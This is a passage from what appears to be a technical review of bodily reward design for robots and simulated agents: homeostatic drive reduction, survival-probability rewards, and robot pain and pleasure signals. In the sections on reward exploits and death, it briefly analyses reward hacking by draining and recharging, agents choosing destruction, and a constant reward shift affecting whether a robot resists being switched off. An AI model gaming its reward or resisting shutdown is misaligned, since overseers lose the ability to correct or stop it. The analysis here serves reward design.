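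A reward can also be fitted too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, returned to the hungry-thirsty grid with 5,196 candidate rewards and episodes of 200 steps. They ranked the rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and found that the rankings were largely uncorrelated. They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward and an algorithm for a similar grid. Of the experts, 68 per cent fitted their reward too closely to their algorithm or its settings, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the one they intended. A battery penalty tuned for one robot might therefore need retuning after a software update, even if the robot stays in the same house.

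Sorg found a reward that worked in two small worlds without retuning. The agent's model couldn't represent either world properly. The first had a dark room where the agent's location sensor failed, and the second had a fan that blew it backwards. The reward combined eating, a penalty for being in places where the agent's recent predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. In the dark-room world, where the reward was tuned, the agent ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps with it and 14 with a reward for eating alone. With the same reward in the windy world, the agent ate 78, compared with 81 with a reward tuned there and 34 with a reward for eating alone. The worlds were similar in other respects, but the same three weights worked in both because they compensated for a weakness that the agent had in both.

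### Rewards that evolve without a designer

All of these experiments used a fitness function written by a researcher. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) instead let survival and reproduction determine which rewards spread. Their simulated agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy had more children and were less likely to die. Each child inherited the values of its rewards for eating and for motor effort from its parent, with random mutations, but had to learn all its behaviour from scratch.

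After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was almost always positive in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya expected effort to become slightly unpleasant, like fatigue, because it used up energy. This happened in three runs, but in the other two, agents evolved a large positive reward for effort. The researchers suggest that this reward gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food. When the food moved periodically, the reward for effort was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was very plentiful, neither reward evolved much, because agents survived almost regardless of what they found rewarding.

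A robot could measure motor effort from its own motors in any environment. But even in the same environment, the evolved reward for motor effort was positive in some runs and negative in others. Another set of runs included poisonous food that drained energy, yet in most of them the agents evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food. A reward with the wrong sign can survive selection if it doesn't reduce fitness enough.

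Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators and let the prey evolve a reward or penalty for seeing them. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a penalty, which the researchers call fear. In the other two, the prey were attracted to predators but even more strongly to each other, and living in groups may have made individual escape less important. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths, which made them better at hunting. When stationary pitfalls replaced the predators, the prey evolved no fear of them, although one fall took away 10 units of energy and prey typically needed 10 to 20 to survive. Unlike predators, the pitfalls stayed still and didn't kill outright, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

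Fear of predators is a negative reward triggered by what an animal sees. A penalty for damage can't replace it, because an animal can't learn from being eaten. Similarly, a robot can't learn from a fall down a lift shaft, so it would need a penalty for approaching the edge as well as one for damage. But warning signs vary between environments much more than damage does, so a robot that needs them loses part of the advantage of a bodily reward.

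### Choosing the range

Animals inherit rewards that suited their ancestors' environments. Many theories explain those rewards by the body's need to stay near certain desired values, such as a normal temperature. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that these theories ultimately rely on evolution to explain where the desired values came from. A robot has no ancestors, so its designer has to decide which environments its reward should suit.

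A bodily reward can therefore be good only for a particular learner and range of environments. A battery penalty tuned in small flats is tuned for short trips to the dock. In a large warehouse, the robot can still compute the penalty and its sign is still right, but its best size may be quite different. Including warehouses in the range would help, though the best compromise might not suit either setting well. The definition of an optimal reward also uses average fitness, so an optimal reward can still fail badly in a rare environment. A designer who cares about the worst case would have to include it in the fitness function.

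Searching for rewards that work across a realistic range of environments would be very slow with a physical robot. At one step per second, a 75,000-step life takes about 21 hours, so testing 3,240 rewards for one life each would take more than seven years. Designers will have to do most of the search in simulation, where the range is limited to the houses, floors and accidents that someone thought to include.

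## Homeostatic reward: turning bodily needs into a number

To find a good bodily reward, a designer can derive one from a theory of what a body needs instead of testing thousands of candidates. The designer chooses a desired value for each bodily quantity that has to stay within bounds, such as the robot's charge and motor temperature. The robot earns reward when these quantities move closer to their desired values overall, and loses reward when they move further away. Biologists call the regulation of such quantities *homeostasis*, so this kind of reward is called a *homeostatic reward*.

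### Hull's drives and Ashby's machine

Homeostatic reward combines Clark Hull's idea that a fall in drive is rewarding with an idea from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In the 1940s, Ashby thought of an animal as a system that must keep a few *essential variables*, such as body temperature, within limits to survive. He built a machine called the homeostat, which responded to disturbances by changing its own settings until its variables were stable again. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) describes homeostats as general-purpose learning machines. But they searched for new settings at random, which doesn't work for complicated problems.

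Hull's theory couldn't explain exploration, why animals eat before they are hungry, or why money is rewarding when it doesn't reduce any drive by itself. It also implied that food should be rewarding however it enters the body. But rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk they can drink, and don't learn to do so for milk that goes straight into the stomach.

Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. If a fall in drive counts as reward, a value function can assign value to money or an early meal because of the later falls in drive they lead to. They developed the theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). To explain the stomach-feeding result, that paper proposes that animals use taste to estimate how much good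 a food will do them before they digest it, so food they can't taste produces no reward. A robot that can measure its charge directly doesn't need such an estimate.

### Drive, and reward as its fall

Suppose a kitchen robot has two essential variables, battery charge and motor temperature. Each has a desired value, its *set point*. The battery's set point is the charge its maker recommends, somewhat below its physical capacity, and "full" here means at the set point. A deviation of 0 means a variable is at its set point, and 1 means it is far enough away to stop the robot, so a half-empty battery has a deviation of 0.5.

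The *drive*, D, combines all the deviations x₁, x₂ and so on into one number:

D = (|x₁|ⁿ + |x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The designer chooses the constants n and m. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, where D₀ is the drive before the step and D₁ is the drive after it:

r = D₀ − D₁

The reward depends only on changes, so a robot that sits still with a half-empty battery gets a reward of zero. Neither formula has a term for the robot's surroundings.

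Papers on this subject use the letters n and m inconsistently. With the formula as written here, the theory's predictions about behaviour require n > m > 1. Keramati and Gutkin give this condition correctly in 2014, but their 2011 paper has m > n > 2, which would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal. A recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), has m > n > 1, which is correct because it also swaps the letters in the formula.

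With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single deviation is just its square. The reward for adding 0.1 to the battery's charge then depends on the condition of the whole body:

| Condition before charging | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery 0.5 below full | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Battery 0.2 below full | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Battery 0.5 below full, motors 0.5 too hot | 0.354 | 0.297 | 0.057 |
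| Battery already full | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The same amount of charge gives three times as much reward at a deficit of 0.5 as at a deficit of 0.2. Deprivation has a similar effect in animals. Hungrier rats, for example, work harder for a portion of food before they give up. In the robot, this effect depends on n being greater than m. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, and with cool motors the robot gets a reward of 0.1 at either deficit.

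Hot motors reduce the reward for charging from 0.09 to 0.057, because the needs compete. This happens only when m is greater than 1, since with m equal to 1 the drive would be a simple sum and motor heat would not affect the reward for charging. The competition helps the robot deal with its most urgent problem first. When the battery is only 0.2 below full but the motors are 0.5 too hot, charging by 0.1 earns 0.003 and cooling the motors by 0.1 earns 0.088. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar competition in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

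Charging a full battery gives a negative reward because it moves the battery away from its set point. Some earlier models instead calculated reward by multiplying the size of a need by the amount the animal received, which can reward excess. If the motors are 0.2 too cold, warming them by 0.2 gives a reward of 0.04, the highest possible. Warming them by 0.5 leaves them 0.3 too hot and gives a reward of −0.05. A multiplying rule that agrees with the drive formula for small changes would give 0.2 for the same 0.5 of warming.

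The formula also makes the robot averse to risk. At a deficit of 0.5, a dock that always adds 0.2 gives a reward of 0.16. A faulty dock that adds 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise supplies the same average charge, but its average reward is only 0.12. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this caution makes sense for animals, because a rare large deviation may kill them when frequent small ones would not.

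Since the reward for charging depends on the robot's condition, that condition has to be part of the learner's state. This can make learning much harder. A robot that distinguishes 100 positions, 20 charge levels and 20 temperatures has 40,000 states to learn about instead of 100. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a table of all the combinations soon becomes impractical, so later researchers have used neural networks instead.

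### What the robot ends up maximising

The reward for one step depends only on whether the body got better or worse, but the robot maximises a discounted sum over many steps:

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the other terms in the same way gives:

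G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase G only by reducing the discounted sum of future drives. The policy that maximizes reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

This result follows from the definition of reward, as one of the 2014 paper's reviewers pointed out, so it isn't evidence about animals. It is still useful to a designer, who can specify a long-term goal and give the robot feedback on every step towards it. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) proved the same result for continuous time and dropped the unrealistic assumption that the body changes only when the agent acts. A robot's battery loses charge even when the robot does nothing, so reaching the set point once isn't enough.

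Because the sum covers the future, the robot may accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. Suppose a heavy lift will warm the motors by 0.5. If the robot starts at the set point, its drive will be 0.25 after the lift. If it first cools its motors to 0.2 below the set point, its drive will be 0.04 before the lift and 0.09 after it, or 0.13 in total. Animals also learn to prepare this way. When laboratory animals regularly received a signal before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the drop in their temperature became smaller over the days. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal.

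### Why the reward needs discounting

Without discounting (γ = 1), the penalty for future drives disappears from the formula. Total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. A robot that spends all day with a nearly flat battery and recharges at midnight earns the same total reward as one that stays charged all day.

Discounting gives the robot more reward for recharging early. With γ at 0.9, a robot with a half-empty battery receives 0.25 if it recharges fully on the next step, but only about 0.087 if it waits ten steps. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. Another reviewer found that implausible, because an animal whose temperature has reached 45°C can't simply return to normal later. The reviewer thought it more likely that animals discount because the future is uncertain. That is a good objection to the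 biological claim, but a robot can recover from a nearly flat battery, so its designer still needs discounting.

The formula also prevents a common exploit. If the robot got a fixed bonus for charging, it could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. With homeostatic reward, draining a full battery by 0.1 gives a reward of −0.01, and recharging it later gives +0.01, discounted because it comes later, so the cycle produces a small net loss. Unfortunately, leaving the dock to wash the dishes produces the same kind of loss, because that also drains the battery.

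This protection resembles that of *potential-based shaping*, a way of speeding up learning by giving extra feedback. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward without changing which policies are best. Φ, the *potential*, can be any function that gives each state a number. If the potential is −D, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

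D₀ − D₁ = (D₀ − γD₁) − (1 − γ)D₁

The part in brackets is pure shaping. It gives the robot quick feedback on whether an action helped, but has no effect on which policy is best. The robot's preference for a healthy body comes entirely from the other part, a small penalty on the drive at each step. A designer who mistook the missing γ for an error and used D₀ − γD₁ as the whole reward would remove that preference, because every policy would then earn exactly D₀ over an endless run.

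### What death costs

A robot that destroys itself stops receiving rewards, and a badly chosen bodily reward can make that attractive. The simplest alternative to homeostatic reward is to penalise the drive itself, with r = −D₁ for the first step. Suppose a robot can never get its battery closer than 0.2 to full, perhaps because its dock is weak. It can carry on like this, or drive into a pond, which ruins the battery at once and gives it a deviation of 1. With γ at 0.99, the totals are:

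| Reward | Carries on for ever | Enters the pond, rewards stop | Enters the pond, rewards continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Minus the drive | −4 | −1 | −100 |

If rewards stop at death, the robot with the plain penalty scores higher by ending up in the pond. It loses 1 point there, but if it carries on it loses 0.04 points per step forever. A permanent deficit of just over 0.1 would be enough to make the pond the better choice. The penalty of one point per step for a low battery has the same flaw if training ends when the battery is flat.

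Homeostatic reward avoids this problem. Entering the pond raises the drive from 0.04 to 1, which gives a reward of −0.96. Every later reward at that fatal deviation would be zero because the drive would no longer change. The total is therefore the same whether the rewards stop at death or continue forever.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of the problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. For AIXI, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If the agent knows its environment and all its possible rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can. If the rewards are zero or positive, it will avoid death as long as it has something to gain by living. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't normally change an agent's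 behaviour, but here it can. If 1 were added to the plain penalty on every step, the kitchen robot would get 96 for carrying on and 0 for the pond. The constant can also affect whether a robot resists being switched off.

Homeostatic reward penalises only the deviations it measures. If the drive includes charge and temperature but not damage, a robot destroyed by a fall down a lift shaft with a full battery and cool motors gets the same reward as one that stays in perfect condition indefinitely. Even a drive that includes damage fails if the fall destroys the sensors before the last reading reaches the learner. A designer can handle both cases by setting a penalty for death by hand, as *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) did when it trained a program to treat simulated patients with sepsis. It rewarded the program for reducing damage to the body, which is similar to rewarding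 a reduction in drive, but also subtracted 250 points if the patient died.

Gradual dangers are easier to learn about than sudden ones, because the drive rises before anything fatal happens. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way at each step. Every step outwards brought an immediate penalty, and in a million steps the agent never got more than 40 units away. The drive doesn't rise before a robot falls down a lift shaft, and a robot that takes sudden risks and survives may even become overconfident. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends towards zero the longer it survives, even if its environment is dangerous.

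### Rewarding the chance of survival

The drive formula doesn't explain how serious a hot motor is compared with a low battery. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that rewards made by hand don't guarantee survival, and instead started from the probability that an agent survives a given number of steps. If its chances of surviving each step are p₁, p₂ and so on, its chance of surviving them all is p₁ × p₂ × …. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Yoshida's reward for each step is therefore the logarithm of the chance of surviving it:

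r = log p

In Yoshida's example, a simulated agent had a battery level E between 0 and 100, and its chance of surviving a step was exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). The reward was the natural logarithm of that chance, −(E − 60)²/1000. At 60, the agent was certain to survive and the reward was 0. At 30, its chance was 41 per cent and the reward was −0.9, and at 0, its chance was 3 per cent and the reward was −3.6. Eating poison halved the chance of survival, which reduced the reward by 0.69. An agent on a 3-by-3 grid learned from this reward to keep its battery near 60 and avoid the poison.

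The reward in this example is the negative of a drive with a set point of 60. But the designer no longer has to decide how to weigh poison against a low battery, because each is weighted by how likely it is to kill the robot. For instance, being poisoned is as bad as having a battery level of about 34. Keramati and Gutkin interpret their drive in a related way, as minus the logarithm of the probability that an organism is in a given bodily state.

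The survival probabilities are hard to know. A robot with 10 per cent charge will almost certainly still be working one second later. Its actual chance of surviving the next step stays close to 1 until the battery is flat and then drops to 0, so a reward based on that chance gives no warning. Yoshida addresses this by making the boundary between life and death gradual. For a real robot, though, a gradual boundary has to reflect how hard it will be to recover. That depends on the distance to the next dock, as does the best size of a battery penalty.

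The logarithm also makes the robot more cautious than survival requires. Suppose one route gives a 60 per cent chance of survival. Another is equally likely to lead to a safe road or to one with a 30 per cent chance, for an average of 65 per cent. The second route is better for survival, but its average log reward is −0.60, compared with −0.51 for the first. This is consistent with Yoshida's proof, which shows only that the reward maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) instead has the learner estimate the probability of survival itself, which would favour the second route.

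A reward of log p is never positive, so it can make an early death attractive, as the plain penalty can. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by adding up the rewards for every step to the end of the period, whether or not the agent would still be alive. In the experiment, episodes ended at death, but the agent still learned to survive, probably because the penalty at each step was almost zero when the battery level was near 60.

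A reward can combine survival probabilities with the fall in drive. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a model to predict a patient's risk of death from current observations, then gave reward for any fall in the log-odds of death. Reducing the risk from 20 to 10 per cent gives a reward of 0.81, and reducing it from 2 to 1 per cent gives 0.70. A robot's maker could use records of breakdowns in the same way, so that data would determine the drive instead of a choice of n and m, though the records would still come from particular environments. There is also some evidence that rewarding changes works better in practice. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards and found that the fall in drive performed best.

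### Overeating and drugs

The journal *eLife* at first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper. Among other objections, its editors pointed out that people and many animals overeat and take drugs, which seemed to contradict the theory's basic assumption that animals act to keep their bodies stable.

Keramati and Gutkin replied that the system can malfunction. An animal that judges food by its taste will overvalue saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. For foods rich in sugar, fat or salt, they added a bonus T that doesn't depend on hunger:

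r = D₀ − D₁ + T

In their simulation, a hungry agent given ordinary food ate until it reached its set point and stayed there. Given tastier food with the same nutritional value, it ate more and settled above the set point. They also suggested that drug use might raise the set point itself, so that an addict needs more of the drug to feel normal. According to Yoshida and colleagues, a later model of cocaine addiction using an extended version of the theory reproduced escalating use and relapse.

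These additions make the theory harder to test, since a bonus or a movable set point could explain almost any excess. Reviewers had already complained that n and m could be chosen freely. Keramati and Gutkin responded with specific predictions, such as that if each press of a lever suddenly delivers a smaller portion, an animal should briefly press much faster before settling at a new rate. Older models, in which an animal acts only when it falls below its set point, predict no such burst.

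A robot's designer could accidentally cause a problem like overeating in animals. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.02 each time the robot charges by 0.1, to help it learn to use its dock. Charging a full battery by 0.1 now earns 0.01 instead of −0.01. Keramati and Gutkin show that when the drive equals the squared deviation from the set point, a bonus of T for each portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), which is 0.1 here. The robot will overcharge its battery even though its sensor is accurate and its set point hasn't changed.

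## How pain and pleasure differ as signals

Homeostatic reward treats pain and pleasure as the negative and positive values of one quantity. If the kitchen robot's motors heat up and then cool down, the robot loses points and later regains about as many. In animals, the two signals are less symmetrical. A burn makes an animal pull away at once and may change how it moves for weeks, whereas pleasure mostly keeps it doing what it is already doing. Researchers who build pain or pleasure into robots use the words for several mechanisms, only some of which are rewards.

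### Four things called robot pain

Suppose the robot's hand touches a hot pan, and a sensor detects that the heat is about to damage the skin. Detecting actual or impending damage is called *nociception*. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, distinguish it from pain, which the standard medical definition treats as an unpleasant experience. Detection alone doesn't change the robot's behavior, since the robot could just log the readings.

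The hand may then pull back by a fixed rule, which is a reflex. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found that most uses of nociception in robotics are limited to reflexes. For example, Kuehn and Haddadin built a system that grades contacts as none, light, moderate or severe and adjusts the withdrawal to match. A reflex works the first time, which learned behaviour can't do, but a robot with only a reflex doesn't learn to avoid the pan. Reflexes can also be limited to certain environments. One system that protects a humanoid robot when it falls was designed for robot football and suits only even floors.

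The robot needs a penalty to learn to avoid the pan. A designer can take a point off for anything, including a broken plate, so the penalty doesn't have to involve damage to the robot.

Finally, the burn may leave the skin weak after the hand has cooled. The robot needs a lasting estimate of its injury, even though its heat sensor is back to normal. Matsunaga and colleagues programmed a simple version, in which a robot backs away from an obstacle and avoids the spot until its simulated pain fades. A lasting signal could also protect people, for instance by warning them that a collision has left the robot's shell rough or sharp.

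### Learning to reach with punishment

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared two uses of the same damage signal, as a penalty and as an extra input. They simulated an arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint. The arm had up to ten steps to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target, and earned a reward only if it succeeded. The signal stood in for real damage by rising as a joint entered the last 10 per cent of its range at either end, and was strongest at the mechanical limit.

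One version of the arm learned from the reward alone. Another also lost points when the damage signal was on. A third received the signal as an input to its neural network but lost no points, and a fourth had both the input and the penalty. An evolutionary search tuned the settings for each version. The researchers then trained the best four sets of settings ten times each.

In a follow-up, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, in *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, varied the shape of the signal. The original one started abruptly at the edge of the danger zone, and they added one that they describe as smooth. These are the averages for both shapes:

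| Training signal | Final error (mm) | Final damage potential | Damage potential summed over training | Final steps per reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 | 3.9 | 95 | 8.4 |
| Reward and abrupt punishment | 36 | 4.9 | 143 | 8.6 |
| Reward and abrupt damage input | 27 | 3.1 | 92 | 8.1 |
| Reward and smooth punishment | 24 | 1.7 | 136 | 8.2 |
| Reward and smooth damage input | 32 | 3.6 | 88 | 8.5 |

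Punishment with the abrupt signal raised the potential for damage during training by half, apparently because the arm took longer to learn to reach. The damage input did not have this effect, and it led to a lower final error than the abrupt signal did. But the final differences from the reward-only arm were too small, given the variation between runs, to be statistically reliable.

The smooth signal reversed the final ranking, with smooth punishment ending at the lowest error and the lowest potential for damage, although it was the slowest to learn. The damage scores use the same formulas as the signals, so scores for different shapes may not be strictly comparable. Combining smooth punishment with the smooth input roughly doubled the final error, to about 50 mm. Two simpler shapes, an on-off signal and a straight line, also slowed learning when used as punishment.

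Smooth punishment looks like the better choice for a robot that learns in simulation, where slow, clumsy training is tolerable. If the robot learns on its own motors, clumsy training can damage them, so the penalty could increase the damage it was meant to prevent.

An earlier study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues found that a penalty at the joint limits sped up learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect the result was lucky, because the earlier study didn't tune its settings systematically and used only one target and starting position at a time.

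Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues say punishment slows learning because reward and punishment are added together. If a reward of 100 coincides with a punishment of 90, the learner receives 10, the same as for a small reward with no punishment. But this can't have happened in their first experiment, because the search had settled on a reward of 10 and a maximum punishment of 0.1. A successful reach always earned at least 9.9, and every other step earned no more than 0.

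The learning algorithm may be a better explanation. It has one network that predicts reward and another that chooses movements, and the second learns only when an outcome is better than predicted. Unexpected pain therefore corrects the prediction but doesn't directly change how the arm moves. Other algorithms also adjust movements when an outcome is worse than predicted, so the result may not apply to them.

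The damage input added no information, because the network could have calculated the same signal from the joint angles it already received. The input probably helped by making dangerous angles easier to detect. The arm with this input had no incentive to avoid its joint limits except that doing so helped it reach the target. A kitchen robot that could work faster by grinding its joints would also need a penalty for doing so.

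### Anticipating harm

A penalty arrives after contact, too late for the robot to avoid the harm. In *Should Robots Feel Pain?*, Richardson, Sur and Ben Amor argue that robots should learn what harm looks like before it happens. This position paper reports no experiment of its own, but credits a 2017 paper by Sur and Ben Amor with showing that a robot can learn to anticipate physical disturbances and their causes from what it sees.

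Richardson and colleagues propose two tests of this ability. In one, a robot fixed in place has to reach for things while a bar rotates through its workspace. In the other, balls fly towards a robot that can move only along a line, and it has to learn from its camera which ones will hit it. They expect the robot will have to endure some hits to learn.

They also object that designers usually write penalties for one task, and they rule out any hard-coded reward in the bar test, such as a pain of 1 whenever the torque on the arm passes a threshold. This goes too far, because a robot can't learn from prediction alone that a blow to the arm is bad. It can only learn that a certain blur in its camera image precedes the blow. Something has to define the blow as bad, and a rule about the arm is less tied to a particular task than a rule about bars or balls. With such a rule, the robot can use its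 value function to anticipate the blow. The sight of an approaching ball gets a low value, just as the hallway to the dock gets a high one.

### Pain as a belief

A robot with a weakened hand has to infer the injury from indirect evidence. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave an inferred pain signal to simulated agents that had no bodies to injure. Each agent moved on a 7-by-7 grid and earned 1 point for every step it spent on a food square. In the harder of two environments, the food moved to another corner after every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step run.

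The agent calculated its "happiness", which could include the food reward, how that reward compared with what it had expected, and how it compared with a fixed aspiration level. Negative happiness counted as a noxious observation and anything else as a harmless one. The agent then used a hidden Markov model, which estimates a changing hidden state from noisy evidence, to calculate its "pain belief", the probability that it was in pain given these observations. Its reward was its happiness minus a multiple of this belief.

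The model had a normal and a chronic version, with settings adapted from research on human pain. In the normal version, a noxious observation is eight times as likely during pain as at other times, and pain usually ends on the next step. After a long run of harmless observations, the believed probability of being in pain is about 5 per cent, and one noxious observation raises it to 67 per cent. After a long run of noxious observations, it is about 75 per cent, and one harmless observation cuts it to 8 per cent, so the pain barely outlasts its cause.

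In the chronic version, noxious observations are equally likely with and without pain, so they don't change the belief, which stays at about 78 per cent.

Petrowski and Gašić searched over 300,000 reward functions for each environment and reported the best of each type. In the harder environment, the average number of steps on the food square over 300 runs was:

| What happiness included | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
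|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food reward and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Comparison with aspiration level | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |

Chronic pain beat normal pain in all three rows, which is surprising because the belief in chronic pain ignores the evidence. But chronic pain in effect subtracts a constant from every reward. Normal pain also subtracts a constant in the top row, because happiness there is never negative, so the agent never makes a noxious observation and its belief stays near 5 per cent.

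Subtracting a constant probably helped because it made the agents explore, as a small penalty for hunger seemed to do in Singh and colleagues' study. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level also subtracts a constant, and it worked about as well without pain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for inferring pain, but it shows that shifting every reward by the same amount can greatly affect learning.

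### Relief and liking

Pleasure also covers several mechanisms. It can be relief, as when a robot gets reward for charging a low battery. It can be liking for something regardless of need, as when a fed rat drinks saccharin. Or it can directly affect the robot's choices without being a reward.

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues studied a form of relief in *Hedonic Value*. Their simulated agent had to eat, rest and interact with objects to keep three internal variables near their set points. Its reward was the improvement in its condition divided by the remaining deficit, adjusted to be larger where useful objects were rare.

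The paper's motivation is that food is more pleasant to a hungry animal, but dividing by the remaining deficit makes the same reduction more rewarding when the need is smaller. Before the adjustment, reducing a single need from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.25, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 1. The formula encourages the agent to finish satisfying a need, whereas homeostatic reward is largest for relieving a severe one.

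When every object met every need, the trained agent chose the action for its most urgent need 72 per cent of the time, even though a fifth of its choices were random. When objects were rare and each met only one need, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. Cos and colleagues attribute this flexibility to their reward, but they didn't test the same agent with a fixed reward. The adjustment for scarcity can't explain the switch, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. More likely, the agent used the nearest object because waiting for the right one would have taken too long.

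*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) added pleasure to a reward based on a robot's need for charge. The simulated robot moved on a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. Its battery held up to 50 units, with a set point of 30, and drained by 0.1, 1 or 3 units per step. The basic reward penalized distance from the set point, although the paper calls it drive reduction. The robot lost 1 point for each unit below 30 and half a point for each unit above, and earned 1 point at the set point. In half of the 12 experiments, each station also gave a fixed pleasure reward of 1 to 4 points, regardless of the robot's charge.

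Pleasure made little difference to the robot that used energy fastest. It stayed at the nearest station when all four charged equally, and at the strongest one when they didn't. The robot that used energy slowest changed its behaviour more. When the stations were equal and there was no pleasure signal, it waited near them and charged when it had to. With pleasure, it spent most of its training inside the most pleasant station.

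This looks like a failure to learn, though Berto and colleagues interpret it as a preference for pleasure over balance. A robot with a full battery at the most pleasant station loses 10 points per step for overcharging and gains 4 for pleasure, a net loss of 6, when it could earn 1 by staying at its set point. Its average reward, which included the pleasure, also got worse during training. When the stations charged at different rates, the slow robot divided its time between the weakest charger and the most pleasant one, and stayed closer to its set point than it had without pleasure. A bonus for liking can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the pleasant station suits the robot's needs.

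### Pleasure that keeps a robot going

In Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, pleasure isn't a reward, and the robot doesn't learn. A physical NAO robot walked around a 2-metre-square arena looking for red balls, which counted as food, and green balls, which counted as drink. Its hunger and thirst rose steadily, and it "died" if either reached 100. It acted on the stronger of two motivations, each given by:

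motivation = need + need × α × cue

The cue is how large the matching ball looks to the robot's camera, and α is the level of pleasure. Suppose hunger is 50 with no food in view, thirst is 40, and the robot is at a drink whose cue is 1. If α is 0.1, thirst scores 44 and the robot leaves to find food. If α is 0.35, thirst scores 54 and the robot keeps drinking.

In one condition, a simulated hormone set α. Each "bite" released some of it, and half of the excess disappeared in about three seconds. In the other conditions α was fixed. Lewis and Cañamero ran each condition ten times, for up to six minutes, in an easy arena and in one where a box separated the food from the drink. Discomfort combines the two needs on a scale from 0 to 100:

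| Pleasure (α) | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Released by meeting needs | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where more pleasure meant less discomfort. In the divided arena, too little pleasure was deadly because the robot left each ball before consuming enough for the journey. Too much was also harmful, because the robot kept satisfying its smaller need while the larger one approached the limit.

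The hormone didn't give the best survival, though the researchers hadn't tuned it. Its advantage was that it made the robot more persistent without making it more distractible. A high fixed α makes the robot stay longer at a ball but also get distracted by balls it doesn't need. The hormone avoids this because its level is high only just after a bite.

A third set of runs tested liking. The arena had six food balls and only two drink balls, and in some runs one kind was made more pleasant by releasing extra hormone unrelated to its nutritional value. The robot died in four of ten runs without the extra pleasure, one with pleasant drink and three with pleasant food. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from these deaths. But average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 with pleasant drink and, less predictably, to 52.2 with pleasant food. The robot consumed more of the pleasant resource, so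 its other need grew, and it then consumed more of the other resource too.

A kitchen robot could use such a mechanism to stay on its dock long enough to charge properly. The hormone depends only on changes in the body, but how persistent the robot should be depends on the distance between docks.

### What adding a constant changes

If pain is negative reward and pleasure is positive reward, the boundary between them is zero. But a designer can move every reward up or down. Adding a constant c to each reward adds this to the total of an endless life:

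c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

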